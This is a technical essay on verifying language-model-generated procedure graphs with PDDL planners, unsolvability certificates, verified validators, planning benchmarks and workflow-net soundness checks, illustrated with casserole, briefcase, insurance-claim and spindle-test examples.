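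Without deletes, and with only positive preconditions and goals, the closure algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time. Bylander also showed that the problem is NP-complete if actions can't delete anything but may require a fact to be false. For example, one action may set a switch to "true" only if it is not already set to "false", while another does the opposite. Since no action can undo the choice, a planner may have to try many combinations of switches to find one that satisfies all the goals.

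Plans may have to be much longer when actions can delete facts. If actions only add facts, a task with six facts never needs more than six actions, because each useful action adds at least one. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, studied tasks in which each action has one precondition and one effect, either of which may be negative. They found a six-fact task whose shortest plan has 39 actions, and a computer search lasting about two weeks showed that no six-fact task of this kind needs more. It was still unknown whether planning with such actions is in NP.

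Edelkamp and colleagues also write that planning without deletes is "known to be NP-complete". This is true of finding a shortest plan but not of finding a plan of any length, so it doesn't contradict the linear-time algorithm. Helmert and Röger prove that finding a shortest plan is hard using set cover, the problem of covering a set of items with as few of the given groups as possible. This hardly matters for SOPStruct, because every plan has to run every step if the goal includes every output and each step has an output of its own.

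### Ignoring deletes on purpose

Planners often ignore deletes. Hoffmann defines the relaxation of an action as the same action with an empty delete list. A planner can quickly solve the relaxed task and use the length of the resulting plan to estimate how far away the real goal is. According to *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011), this idea led to the best running times of its day, on tasks far larger than earlier general-purpose planners could handle.

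Hoffmann also states that every plan for the real task is a plan for the relaxed task. This makes the relaxation useful as a test, because if the relaxed task has no plan, neither does the real one. But a relaxed plan may rely on facts that the real actions would have deleted, so passing the relaxed test is necessary but not sufficient for the real task to have a plan.

The briefcase task is unsolvable without its "take out" action, but the relaxed version of that task has a two-action plan, which is to put the dictionary in the briefcase and then move the briefcase. The move adds the fact that the paycheck is at the office but doesn't delete the fact that it is at home. The paycheck is then in both places, and all three goal facts are true.

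Passing the test is a necessary condition for a plan to exist only if preconditions and goals are positive. Suppose someone adds the goal that the paycheck is not in the briefcase. Taking it out achieves this in the real task, but the relaxed task is unsolvable because the paycheck stays in the briefcase forever. Fast Downward's option for relaxing tasks can cause this problem, as florian (2025) reported on its issue tracker in *Translator option --relaxed should not make solvable tasks unsolvable*. The usual remedy is to introduce a positive fact for the opposite, such as "the paycheck is out of the briefcase", and use that in the goal.

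### One egg for two steps

SOPStruct's encoding has no delete effects, so it is the same as a more realistic encoding after relaxation. Suppose the cook has only one egg and also wants to glaze some bread rolls. "Mix" and "glaze" both list the egg as an input. In the published encoding, the egg stays available after use, so both steps can run and the graph passes.

To represent the fact that the egg gets used up, we can add a predicate `uses-up` and extend the effect of "execute-subtask" with these lines:

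```
(forall (?v - variable)
   (when (uses-up ?v ?s) (not (available ?v))))
```

The problem file then also contains the facts `(uses-up egg mix)` and `(uses-up egg glaze)`. Whichever of "mix" and "glaze" the planner runs first uses up the egg, so the other can never run, and without "mix" there is no casserole. No action brings the egg back, so a complete search proves that the task is unsolvable. The closure algorithm would still pass the graph because it adds facts and never removes any.

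Deletes can also restrict the order of steps without making the task impossible. Suppose the cook wants to weigh the egg instead of glazing the rolls. A topological sort, which places each step after its dependencies, may well put "mix" before "weigh", since neither depends on the other. The planner has to put "weigh" first, because mixing uses up the egg.

Adding such rules can also require changing the goal. If "place" uses up the mixture, a goal that includes the outputs of all steps becomes unreachable even for a good recipe, because the mixture is gone by the end. The goal should then include only the final products, or facts that record which steps have run.

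Quantities raise the same issue. The casserole needs two teaspoons of butter in the mixture and four on top. With five teaspoons in total, there is enough butter for either step but not for both. Hoffmann extends the relaxation to numbers by ignoring decreases, so five teaspoons would be enough under it. A planner that tracks the amounts would find the shortage. Two dishes that need the same oven don't cause a shortage in a classical plan, because it runs one action at a time and the dishes can use the oven in turn. Checking whether both can be ready by seven o'clock requires a planner that also handles time.

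### When is a planner worth running?

For SOPStruct's graphs as published, a topological sort combined with a comparison of fields is a better test than the planner. If a graph gets full marks on the dependency score and the "input from dependency" score, every input that a step expects from elsewhere is an output of one of its listed dependencies. If the sort also succeeds, the steps can run in the sorted order, so the planner is certain to find a plan. But the planner also passes the circular graph of "revise" and "review", which the sort would reject. Garg and colleagues already compute both scores, so adding a sort would make the planner redundant. The planner requires a translation into PDDL and gives a less strict result, though it isn't slow on such tasks because, as Helmert notes, no action can make a solvable relaxed task unsolvable.

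*Omni-IO Skills* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system without a planner, in which an AI agent produces sets of related files, such as slides, illustrations and a narrated video. The system checks that every reference in the dependency graph points to something and that the graph has no cycle, then runs the steps in waves, much like the rounds of the closure algorithm. This approach is sensible for such files because an illustration is still available after it has been used in a video.

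A planner becomes worthwhile when a step can undo something that another step needs, such as by using up a supply or editing a document so that its approval lapses. It can also help when choosing one way to reach the goal rules out others. In either case, the encoding must include the relevant deletes or negative conditions, because a planner can't find a conflict that isn't in the action descriptions.

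Language models can write such actions, and checking them is a more suitable job for a planner. Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024), in *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write complete PDDL models for five domains, with five runs each. Ordinary consistency checks came first and caught many errors, most often undeclared parameters or parameters of the wrong type. Fast Downward then tested whether the goal was reachable. The goal was reachable in every run for the three simpler domains, but unreachable in one of the five runs for household tasks and four of the five for changing a tyre.

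Even these failures don't always require a full search. Smirnov and colleagues trace unreachable goals mainly to flawed actions and to missing or misused predicates, and they first learn about unreachable actions from Fast Downward's translation stage, before the search begins. If no action produces a fact that the goal needs, the closure algorithm finds the problem as reliably as a full search does.

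## What do a pass and a failure prove?

When a planner finds a plan, this proves that the declared actions can turn the declared initial state into the declared goal. Whether the plan works in a real office or kitchen depends on how well the files describe that place.

### The guarantee and its premises

A plan is certain to work if four things are true:

- **Rules:** whenever an action's declared preconditions hold, someone can really carry it out, and it has the declared effects and no other relevant ones.
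- **Initial state:** the facts declared at the start are true.
- **Goal:** every situation that satisfies the declared goal is one the user wants.
- **Plan:** the plan is valid for the task as written.

The proof follows the plan step by step. At the start, the description matches the world because the initial state is true. If the description matches before an action, the action's preconditions are true in the world, so a person can carry it out. The description still matches afterwards because the rules are right. It therefore matches after the last action, when all the goal facts are true. Since the user wants any situation in which those facts are true, the plan gives the user what they want. This also requires the usual assumption in classical planning that only the plan's actions change anything.

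A planner establishes only that a plan is valid for the initial state, goal and rules it is given. In the briefcase story, the initial state was wrong because it omitted a fact about the paycheck. The goal would be wrong if it omitted "paycheck at home", and the rules would be wrong if "move" had no effect on the briefcase's contents. In each case the planner can return a valid plan that sends the paycheck to the office.

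A false premise removes the guarantee, but the plan may still work. For example, an error about an object the plan never involves does no harm.

In SOPStruct, the first three premises all depend on what GPT-4 entered in the node fields, so the guarantee that Garg and colleagues attach to a found plan does not show that those premises are true.

### The same graph for two recipes

A check that looks only at a graph cannot test whether the graph is faithful to a text, because its verdict would be the same whatever the text said.

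The four-step casserole graph is right for the original recipe but wrong for an egg-free version that is otherwise identical. The check receives the same graph for both recipes, so it has to return the same verdict. Whether that verdict is a pass or a failure, it is wrong for one of the recipes.

The check needs a second source of information, such as the text, a trusted model or a record of what happened when somebody followed the procedure. A faster planner or a more detailed encoding doesn't remove that need, and neither does replacing the planner with a language model that sees only the graph.

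Such checks can still be useful. They can reject some graphs without using the source text, because those graphs aren't faithful to any sensible text. Unfaithful graphs may also fail more often than faithful ones, in which case a pass is some evidence of faithfulness. The strength of that evidence has to be measured, and it could differ between language models.

A faithful graph can also fail. Suppose that under an office's written rules, the clerk gives a case number only to a stamped form, and the registrar stamps only forms with a case number. A faithful graph of these rules is circular, so the planner correctly finds no plan. To produce a graph that passes, GPT-4 would have to misrepresent the rules, either by dropping one of the two requirements or by listing the stamp as available from the start.

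### Altered casserole graphs

The table below shows the results of applying the published encoding to the casserole graph and seven altered versions. The goal includes the outputs of all steps, and the inputs of later steps match each change unless otherwise noted.

| Version of the graph | Right for the recipe? | Planner's result |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | yes | plan with 5 actions |
| "Dot" is missing, and "bake" takes the filled dish | no | plan with 4 actions |
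| "Mix" doesn't need the egg | no | plan with 5 actions |
| An invented step, "freeze", comes between "dot" and "bake" | no | plan with 6 actions |
| "Bake" has the description "530°F for 1 hour" | no | plan with 5 actions |
| "Dot" comes after "bake" | no | plan with 5 actions |
| A single step, "heat", turns corn into casserole | no | plan with 1 action |
| "Dot" outputs a "doted dish", but "bake" needs a "dotted dish" | yes, apart from the spelling | no plan |

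All six wrong recipes pass, including one that calls for an hour at 530°F, which a cook would certainly notice. The only graph that fails is a correct recipe with a missing letter, a typo that a cook would hardly notice.

The temperature error doesn't reach the planner because the encoding leaves out the description field, so the problem file is identical to the one for the correct graph. The invented step and the changed order do appear in the file, but their inputs and outputs fit together.

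The missing egg is an example of a general weakness. A plan that works still works after a precondition or goal fact is removed, because each action leads to the same state as before and there is less to check. This is true of every classical planning task, even when actions delete facts. A language model therefore can't turn a pass into a failure by forgetting a requirement. Forgetting an action or a starting fact can cause a failure, however, as with the missing "take out" action in the briefcase domain.

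All six wrong recipes get full marks on SOPStruct's two other rule-based scores if the dependency fields match the altered steps. The misspelt graph loses marks on "input from dependency", so these scores also catch only the typing error.

### A pizza without half of its actions

An older experiment by Smirnov and colleagues shows how a goal can be reachable for the wrong reasons. They asked GPT-4 to describe in prose how to prepare a pizza, including an initial state, a goal and the sequence of actions the plan should contain. GPT-4 then turned this description into a planning model with three to seven actions, depending on the run.

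Fast Downward could reach the goal in all five runs, but its plans used only 48% of the actions GPT-4 had generated for making the pizza. The rest were unnecessary under GPT-4's own rules. Smirnov and colleagues explain that the language model tends to omit important dependencies between actions. For example, if "bake" doesn't require sauce on the dough, a planner can leave out the sauce step.

The share was similar in the logistics domain, at 50%, but plans in gripper, the simplest domain, used every action. The experiment used a GPT-4 version from January 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

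Smirnov and colleagues report unused actions to the language model or the user, and they consider a domain valid for its problem if the plan uses every action. Unused actions are easy to detect and a useful warning, but they can be harmless. For example, a delivery company may not need its aeroplane for a parcel across town. A plan that uses every action can also still contain an invented one. Smirnov and colleagues also say that a reachable goal doesn't guarantee a semantically correct plan without human intervention.

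SOPStruct can't give this warning when its goal includes the outputs of all steps, since its plans then use every step anyway.

### Reasons for finding no plan

When a complete search finds no plan, either the files describe the task wrongly or the real task is impossible.

The misspelt casserole graph and the circular office rules get the same verdict, though they need very different repairs. *Why Couldn't You do that?*, a 2019 paper on explaining unsolvable tasks, describes earlier research on "excuses", which are changes to the initial state or the rules that would make a task solvable. For the casserole, one excuse is to treat "doted dish" and "dotted dish" as the same name. For the office, matching names doesn't help, but making a stamped form available from the start does.

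Excuses help locate a fault, but they don't show which repair is right. In the invoice graph, one excuse matches "signed form" to "approval", which is correct if the signature is the approval. Another makes the approval available from the start, which removes the control.

Planners often run out of time or memory on tasks that have a plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave the planner LAMA 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA solved 15 of the 45 tasks in the Spanner domain. GPT-5 solved all 45, and VAL confirmed its plans, so the 30 tasks LAMA failed to solve all had solutions.

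The gap was even wider in *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), a paper on robot task planning that used deliberately complex problems and a five-minute limit. Fast Downward solved 13 of 48 problems in the Blocksworld domain and 7 of 48 in Grippers, while GPT-5.2 solved all 96. An evaluation that counts timeouts as failures could therefore reject a correct model just because its task is large. This isn't a concern for SOPStruct's graphs, because the closure algorithm tests reachability in linear time.

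Planners can also have bugs. Some planners encode whether a plan of a given length exists as a logical formula and pass it to a solver. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020) wrote such an encoding and proved it correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They used it to test a leading planner of this kind and found that it sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a certain length existed.

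### Certificates of unsolvability

The closure can certify that a dependency graph has no plan. For classical planning in general, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, define a certificate as a set of states with three properties:

- The initial state is in the set.
- No goal state is in the set.
- No action leads from a state in the set to a state outside it.

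A plan would have to leave the set to reach a goal state, but no action leads out of it. Every unsolvable task has such a set, namely the set of all its reachable states.

The certificate can be a single statement instead of a list of states. For the briefcase domain without "take out", the statement "the paycheck is in the briefcase" is enough. It is true at the start, and none of the remaining actions can make it false. It also rules out the goal, since a paycheck inside a briefcase at the office isn't at home. The statement covers six states, and including two that can't be reached doesn't invalidate the proof.

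For the misspelt casserole graph, the statement "neither the dotted dish nor the casserole is available" is enough, and it also points to the misspelt name.

For harder tasks, producing and checking certificates takes considerable effort. Eriksson and her co-authors added certificates to Fast Downward and tested it on 702 unsolvable tasks, using two methods for estimating the distance to the goal:

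| Estimation method | Proved unsolvable without certificates | Produced a certificate | Independent checker confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-max | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

The planner had 30 minutes per task and the checker had four hours. Whenever the checker failed to confirm a certificate, it had run out of time or memory. These figures come from a first prototype.

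The checker itself may have bugs. *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*, a software project, provides a checker proven correct in the proof assistant Lean 4. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends certification to tasks in which actions take time and can overlap. It translates the task into a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and proves this translation correct in Isabelle/HOL. The program that searches the network does not have to be proven correct, because a verified checker examines the certificate it produces.

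A confirmed certificate rules out a timeout or a planner bug as the reason for a failure. It does not show whether the language model misspelt a name or the procedure really is impossible, because the checker does not test whether the files are correct.

### Verified plan validators

VAL can also be wrong. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that it sometimes confuses two different facts. If an action requires `(P OA OB)` and the state contains `(P O AOB)`, VAL treats the precondition as satisfied, probably because the names in both facts form the same string, OAOB, when joined. They used this bug to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted.

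VAL also sometimes rejected a valid plan that contained an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 problems from past planning competitions. The two wrong verdicts did not occur on those competition problems, and Abdulaziz and Lammich take this as an argument for proof over testing.

Their own validator starts from a mathematical definition of a valid plan, written in Isabelle/HOL. The definition takes 50 lines, compared with 224 by their count for the corresponding part of VAL, so a person can more easily check that it is correct. They then wrote a program that is about as fast as VAL and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid under the definition. The program covers most competition problems but not actions with durations.

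The proof doesn't cover the parser, which turns the PDDL files into the data the validator uses. If the parser misreads a precondition, the validator correctly checks the plan against the wrong problem.

A verified validator is worth having where a wrong plan could injure someone. When a language model has written the PDDL, though, verification strengthens what was already the safest assumption, that the validator is correct. The model is much more likely to omit a precondition than to use object names that trigger the bug in VAL.

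### Checking plans against hidden rules

A pass means much more when the rules, initial state and goal come from a trusted planning model, as in the October 2026 benchmark by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, which hides its PDDL files from the language models.

The benchmark has two modes. Offline, the system submits a complete plan or declares the task unsolvable, and VAL checks the plan. Online, an agent acts one step at a time, using tools that either inspect the current state or change it. Before each change, the validator replays all earlier actions together with the new one. If the new action isn't applicable, the episode ends as a failure.

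The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They chose non-reasoning models because they wanted to test prompting methods and agent designs that others had proposed for such models. Each model attempted all 50 tasks with each of six prompting methods offline and three agent designs online, for a total of 1,800 episodes.

GPT-4o did best in both modes. It solved 78% of the solvable tasks offline, when prompted to think step by step, and 40% online. The online mode isn't inherently harder, because an agent could always request the full description, make a complete plan and then carry it out. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions.

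The hidden rules also show how plans fail. Offline, 89% of the failed attempts at solvable tasks contained an inapplicable action. A generated model can hide this kind of error. If the language model had also written the rules and forgotten the same precondition in both the rules and the plan, the plan would have passed.

If the model is trusted, a finding that no plan exists also means that the task itself is unsolvable. The researchers made their ten unsolvable tasks by slightly changing solvable ones, for example by removing the only truck in the city where a package has to go, or by asking for a tower in which every block stands on another, with none at the bottom. The systems recognised that these tasks were unsolvable in 32 of 360 episodes, or 8.9%. Of the 22 offline successes, 13 came from a single task in which the robot could never pick anything up. In 1,440 episodes on solvable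 tasks, the systems wrongly claimed that a task was unsolvable only once.

The benchmark is small, and each combination of model and method ran only once per task. A mistake in the prose descriptions would also count against the tested model.

### Results for newer models

Newer models are much better at finding plans. Corrêa and his co-authors generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of the three classical planners they tested solved 234. When they replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks and GPT-5 solved 152.

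These models received the PDDL files themselves, so the experiment tests whether they can find a plan, not whether they understand a prose description. Even so, the low success rates of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are a poor guide to what newer models can do. The score counts only valid plans, so it doesn't show whether the newer models recognise tasks that have no valid plan.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, have more recent figures on that. They made 400 unsolvable tasks for agents that use software tools, by adding contradictory constraints, withholding information, removing a necessary tool or making an image or video inaccessible. The table shows how often four of their twelve models refused, in per cent:

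| Model | Contradictory constraints | Missing information | Missing tool | Inaccessible image or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 39 | 30 | 64 |

Both studies tested GPT-4o. It refused 78% of the tasks with contradictory constraints, but recognised unsolvability in only 14 of 90 attempts on the tasks with hidden PDDL. A contradiction may be easier to notice when it is written into the request than when it follows only from the domain's rules. GPT-4o's high score on contradictions therefore doesn't show that it can recognise an unsolvable planning task.

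The two benchmarks also differ in how they establish that a task is unsolvable. Sun and colleagues have no formal rules for their tasks and rely on a language model for scoring, so no planner can confirm that a task has no solution. If a model found a legitimate way to complete the task without the removed tool, the benchmark could count its plan as a failure to refuse.

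## Is one successful run enough for a procedure with branches and loops?

A classical plan describes a single run, which is enough for the casserole because the cook does the same things every time. Many other procedures contain decisions whose outcome nobody can choose in advance. For example, a plan that works for a justified insurance claim doesn't show what happens to an unjustified one.

### Some run or every run

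Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over time. In the version called CTL, E means "on some run", A "on every run", F "at some point" and G "at every point". Three combinations matter here:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| EF goal | Some run from the start reaches the goal. |
| AG EF goal | Whatever state a run gets into, some continuation from there reaches the goal. |
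| AF goal | Every run reaches the goal. |

A planner tests only whether some run reaches the goal (EF goal). It does not test whether the goal stays reachable from every state a run can get into (AG EF goal), or whether every run eventually reaches the goal (AF goal). If a finished case stays finished, AF goal implies AG EF goal, which implies EF goal. Neither implication holds in reverse.

### A step that waits for both branches

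In 1997 van der Aalst, in *Verification of Workflow Nets*, used the example of an insurer that handles claims for car damage. Staff check the insurance and contact the garage, in either order. They then pay for the damage if the claim is justified and send a letter of rejection if it isn't. Suppose a language model adds a final step, "archive", that requires the outputs of both branches:

| Step | Inputs | Inputs from dependencies | Output |
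|---|---|---|---|
| decide | claim | none | decision |
| pay damage | none | decision | receipt |
| send letter | none | decision | letter |
| archive | none | receipt, letter | closed file |

Staff can never archive a claim, because archiving requires both a receipt and a letter, and they produce only one of the two for each claim. The graph still passes under SOPStruct's encoding, which can't express that the two branches exclude each other. The closure algorithm therefore runs both branches and then "archive".

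An ordinary planner finds this deadlock if the encoding includes the choice. We can replace "decide" with two actions, "accept" and "reject", each of which uses up the undecided claim and enables one branch. The claim can then be in only five states: undecided, accepted, rejected, paid or answered with a letter. "Archive" can't run in any of them, so a complete search proves that there is no plan.

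However, the planner itself picks the outcome of the decision. If "archive" needs only the receipt, the planner accepts the claim, pays and archives. It can finish without checking rejected claims, which get stuck after the letter.

The backward search that Xavier and colleagues run from the exits of a workflow graph has the opposite weakness. It finds the stuck letters but misses the original deadlock, because it only follows edges, and both branches have an edge to "archive". The table compares the tests, with the closed file as the planner's goal:

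| "Archive" needs | SOPStruct's encoding | Planner with "accept" and "reject" | Search along edges | Can staff archive every claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| receipt and letter | pass | no plan | pass | no |
| receipt only | pass | plan | dead end at "send letter" | no |
| receipt or letter | pass | plan | pass | yes |

SOPStruct's encoding can express the "or" in the last row by matching both names to a third, such as "record".

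People make this mistake too. *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, by van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, cites research on 604 reference process models from the software company SAP. More than 20% were flawed, and many of the errors came from opening a branch with one kind of split and closing it with a different kind of join.

### The spindle test in PADME

Garg and colleagues' later system, PADME, has explicit decision nodes. In one example, a factory assembles a spindle and tests it. A spindle that fails goes to maintenance, and one that passes completes the procedure. PADME picks the branch at run time based on the test result.

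Under SOPStruct's encoding with the all-outputs goal, a plan for this graph would have to include both maintenance and successful completion. The planner would find such a plan, but in it the spindle would both fail and pass the same test. Making the two outcomes mutually exclusive while keeping the goal would be worse, since the planner would then reject a correct graph.

Requiring the plan to reach only one leaf node avoids the contradiction, but then a procedure can pass with a single working branch. A better requirement is that every state can still lead to either completion or maintenance. Whether the procedure may end in maintenance depends on the factory and can't be determined from the graph.

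PADME's traversal algorithm could get stuck after a decision. As printed, it schedules a step only once it has scheduled all of that step's parents. A step where the two branches rejoin would never run unless the system removed the branch not taken, and the paper doesn't say whether it does.

### Sound workflow nets

Van der Aalst models procedures as Petri nets. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which represent tasks. A task can run if each of its input places holds a token. Running it removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place. Removing a token is a delete effect in planning terms, so if two tasks need the same token, only one of them can run.

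A workflow net is a Petri net with one start place and one end place, in which every task and every other place lies on a path between the two. It is sound if it meets three conditions when it begins with a single token in the start place:

| Condition | Definition | A fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Option to complete | From every reachable state, some run leads to the state with one token in the end place and no others. | Staff can never archive a rejected claim. |
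| Proper completion | Whenever the end place holds a token, all other places are empty. | Staff close a claim while a colleague is still waiting to hear from the garage. |
| No dead tasks | For every task, some run includes it. | No claim can ever get to the fraud check. |

A planner can miss all three faults. It needs to find only one successful run, its goal usually doesn't rule out unfinished work elsewhere, and its plan doesn't have to use every task.

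The first condition is AG EF applied to the final state. In *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets*, Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt (2022) write it as i ⊨ ∀G ∃F f, where i is the start state and f is the final state.

The second condition follows from the first, as van der Aalst and colleagues point out. Suppose the end place holds a token while another token is elsewhere. No task can take the token out of the end place, and every task produces at least one token. The net will therefore always have at least two tokens, so it can never reach the state with a single token.

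SOPStruct's all-outputs goal seems intended to check the third condition, "no dead tasks". But that condition requires only that each task appear in some run, while the all-outputs goal requires a single run that includes every task. Such a run is impossible in a procedure with exclusive branches, though "no dead tasks" is still a reasonable requirement there.

The survey by van der Aalst and colleagues also covers weaker conditions. "Easy soundness" requires only that some run reach the proper final state, which is what the planner tests. "Relaxed soundness" requires every task to appear in some successful run. It relies on users to avoid the bad runs, whereas the stricter notions make a workflow "lunacy proof". Relaxed soundness would be reasonable if staff could choose between the branches, but they can't choose whether a spindle passes its test.

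### What checking soundness costs

The original claims process has seven reachable states, so we can check it by hand. The number grows quickly when tasks run in parallel. Twenty parallel tasks, each either done or not done, have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

Blondin and colleagues proved that checking soundness is EXPSPACE-complete in general, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the net. The question had been open for about two decades.

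Van der Aalst showed that for "free-choice" nets the check takes only polynomial time. In these nets, two tasks that compete for a token have exactly the same input places, so nothing happening elsewhere in the process can influence the choice. Of the many commercial workflow systems he had evaluated, only one allowed anything comparable to a net that isn't free-choice. For a procedure made of ordinary decisions and parallel steps, computing time is therefore not a good reason to settle for one successful run.

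Cancellation makes checking harder. If withdrawing a claim removes all outstanding work on it, the net needs "reset arcs", which empty a place however many tokens it holds. Van der Aalst and colleagues prove that soundness is then undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every net. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (2025) extends this result to generalised soundness, which requires any number of cases to finish together. That question had been open for over fifteen years. Both results depend on places that can accumulate tokens without limit. If a process has finitely many states, a program can still list them all.

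*Bounded Loops* (2026) deals with this limit in workflows for AI agents, where a repair step can restore a budget that the agent has already used up. A Petri net represents such a step with a reset arc. The paper therefore proves only that the workflow stops, which is decidable for these graphs. A workflow can stop without finishing, as when a claim gets stuck after the letter of rejection.

### Repeating until it passes

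Suppose the factory repairs a failed spindle and tests it again. SOPStruct and PADME can't represent this loop directly, because their graphs must be acyclic. A graph could instead include a first test, a repair, a second test and so on, up to a fixed number of tests. Or it could contain a single step called "test and repair until it passes", but then no check on the graph would cover the repetition inside that step.

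A model checker can handle the loop. This is a program that explores the states of a system and tests formulas such as AG EF. In the input language of NuSMV, a widely used one, the version without a second test looks like this:

```
MODULE main
VAR
  spindle : {untested, passed, failed, done};
ASSIGN
  init(spindle) := untested;
  next(spindle) := case
    spindle = untested : {passed, failed};
    spindle = passed   : done;
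    TRUE               : spindle;
  esac;
CTLSPEC EF (spindle = done);
CTLSPEC AG EF (spindle = done);
```

The set `{passed, failed}` allows either outcome. The first formula is true, and the second is false because a failed spindle stays failed. To add the repair, we insert `spindle = failed : untested;` above the line that starts with `TRUE`. Both formulas are then true. AF would still be false, because the model includes a run in which the spindle fails every test.

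A workflow net with this loop is sound for the same reason. Soundness only guarantees that the procedure ends under a fairness assumption, which rules out runs that avoid an available outcome forever. Van der Aalst considers this assumption reasonable because the choices are made by people, applications or external actors, who "should not introduce an infinite loop". The argument is weaker when a spindle has a crack that no repair can fix.

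One successful run is also weaker evidence when a language model decides whether to repeat a step. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, describe a workflow in which a verification agent always sent the work back to an analysis agent. One run cost $47,000, when it should have cost less than $50. They argue that developers have to add an explicit limit because a loop may end only when the model produces a certain value.

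Chen and colleagues' tool, APSIS, looks for cycles without a suitable exit and for steps that wait for inputs that can never all arrive. They tested it on 135 buggy workflows from public bug reports, all of which had passed their frameworks' built-in checks. APSIS found 50% of the bugs with patterns based only on the structure of the graph, and 84% with information about how steps behave, such as which inputs are mandatory. For stalled and runaway workflows, the share rose from 24% to 81%. APSIS also flagged 8% of the repaired versions.

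### Plans for uncertain outcomes

Planning researchers have their own version of these distinctions. In nondeterministic planning, an action such as "test the spindle" can have several outcomes, and the planner doesn't control which one occurs. It looks for a policy, a rule that gives the next action for each state, instead of a fixed sequence:

- A weak plan reaches the goal if the outcomes happen to be favourable.
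- A strong plan reaches the goal whatever the outcomes are.
- A strong cyclic plan may repeat actions, but from every state it can get into, some sequence of outcomes leads to the goal.

Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans correspond to the CTL formulas EF, AF and AG EF for the runs that the policy allows. "Test, and if the spindle fails, repair it and test again" is a strong cyclic plan. No strong plan exists, because the spindle could fail any number of times.

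This suits procedures in which people make some choices and the world makes others better than soundness does, because a policy can avoid a bad option, whereas soundness requires every option to be safe. But the search is harder. Deciding whether a strong or strong cyclic plan exists is EXPTIME-complete even if the planner can always observe the current state, so the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the description.

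The description must also list the unfavourable outcomes. *Lean4Agent* assumes that a language-model step can satisfy its postconditions whenever its preconditions hold. Under that assumption, a workflow can pass even if it has no way to handle a failed step.

### Model checking a generated plan

A model checker covers every run of the model it receives, but that model may have only one run. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 translate written plans into NuSMV models. A variable called `stage` moves through the plan's actions in a fixed order, and the formula to check is F(goal), written in LTL, a temporal logic in which a formula must be true on every run. If the model has only one run, checking every run is the same as checking some run, so the model checker does much the same job as a plan validator.

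The translation also introduced errors. The table compares model checking with simply asking the language model whether the plan is valid, in per cent:

| Model and method | No verdict | Accuracy of the verdicts given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, model checking | 34.6 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5, model checking | 6.9 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0 | 99.6 |

If we count missing verdicts as errors, GPT-5's accuracy with model checking falls to about 89%. Ramani and colleagues value model checking for its formal guarantees. But they also report that some of the models GPT-5 wrote passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan's intent, so the guarantees for those models apply to a different plan.

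### Processes that are sound by construction

We can avoid checking for soundness afterwards by using a notation that can only express sound processes. Van der Aalst's 1997 paper contains the basic idea, which is to start with a single task and repeatedly replace a task with two tasks in sequence, two alternatives, two parallel tasks or a repetition. Every replacement preserves soundness, and three of them are enough to build the claims process.

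Kourani et al. (2024), in *Process Modeling With Large Language Models*, apply this idea to generated processes. Their system has a language model write in the Partially Ordered Workflow Language (POWL) and converts the result into a Petri net or a BPMN diagram. POWL combines smaller models into larger ones. A partial order specifies which parts must come before others, and separate operators express choices and loops. A choice forms a complete block, so a later step runs only after the block finishes and can't require the outputs of both branches. POWL also allows legitimate loops, unlike SOPStruct's graphs.

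This is a good way to prevent deadlocks, though it excludes some sound processes. Van der Aalst gives an example that his rules can't produce, a claims process in which staff may inform the customer at certain points without affecting the rest of the claim. POWL is more flexible than older block-based notations but still covers only some Petri nets.

If process models are sound by construction, even an incorrect one is sound. According to *ProMoAI* (2024), which presents a tool based on POWL, the notation treats all tasks as concurrent unless the model specifies otherwise. If the language model omits the constraint that "obtain consent" must come before "draw blood", the process is still sound but allows either order.

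Soundness doesn't depend on the names of the tasks either. The claims process has four named tasks, which can be assigned to the four positions in the net in 24 ways. All 24 nets are sound. Four of them allow the same sequences of tasks as the original. Each of the other 20 allows staff to pay for the damage before they have both checked the insurance and contacted the garage.

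## How often do structures that pass differ from the reference?

The drift rate is the share of planner-solvable outputs that are unfaithful. Researchers estimate it by comparing outputs with a reference. Every comparison method introduces errors, because strict ones count harmless differences as drift and loose ones miss real mistakes.

### Matching up to renaming

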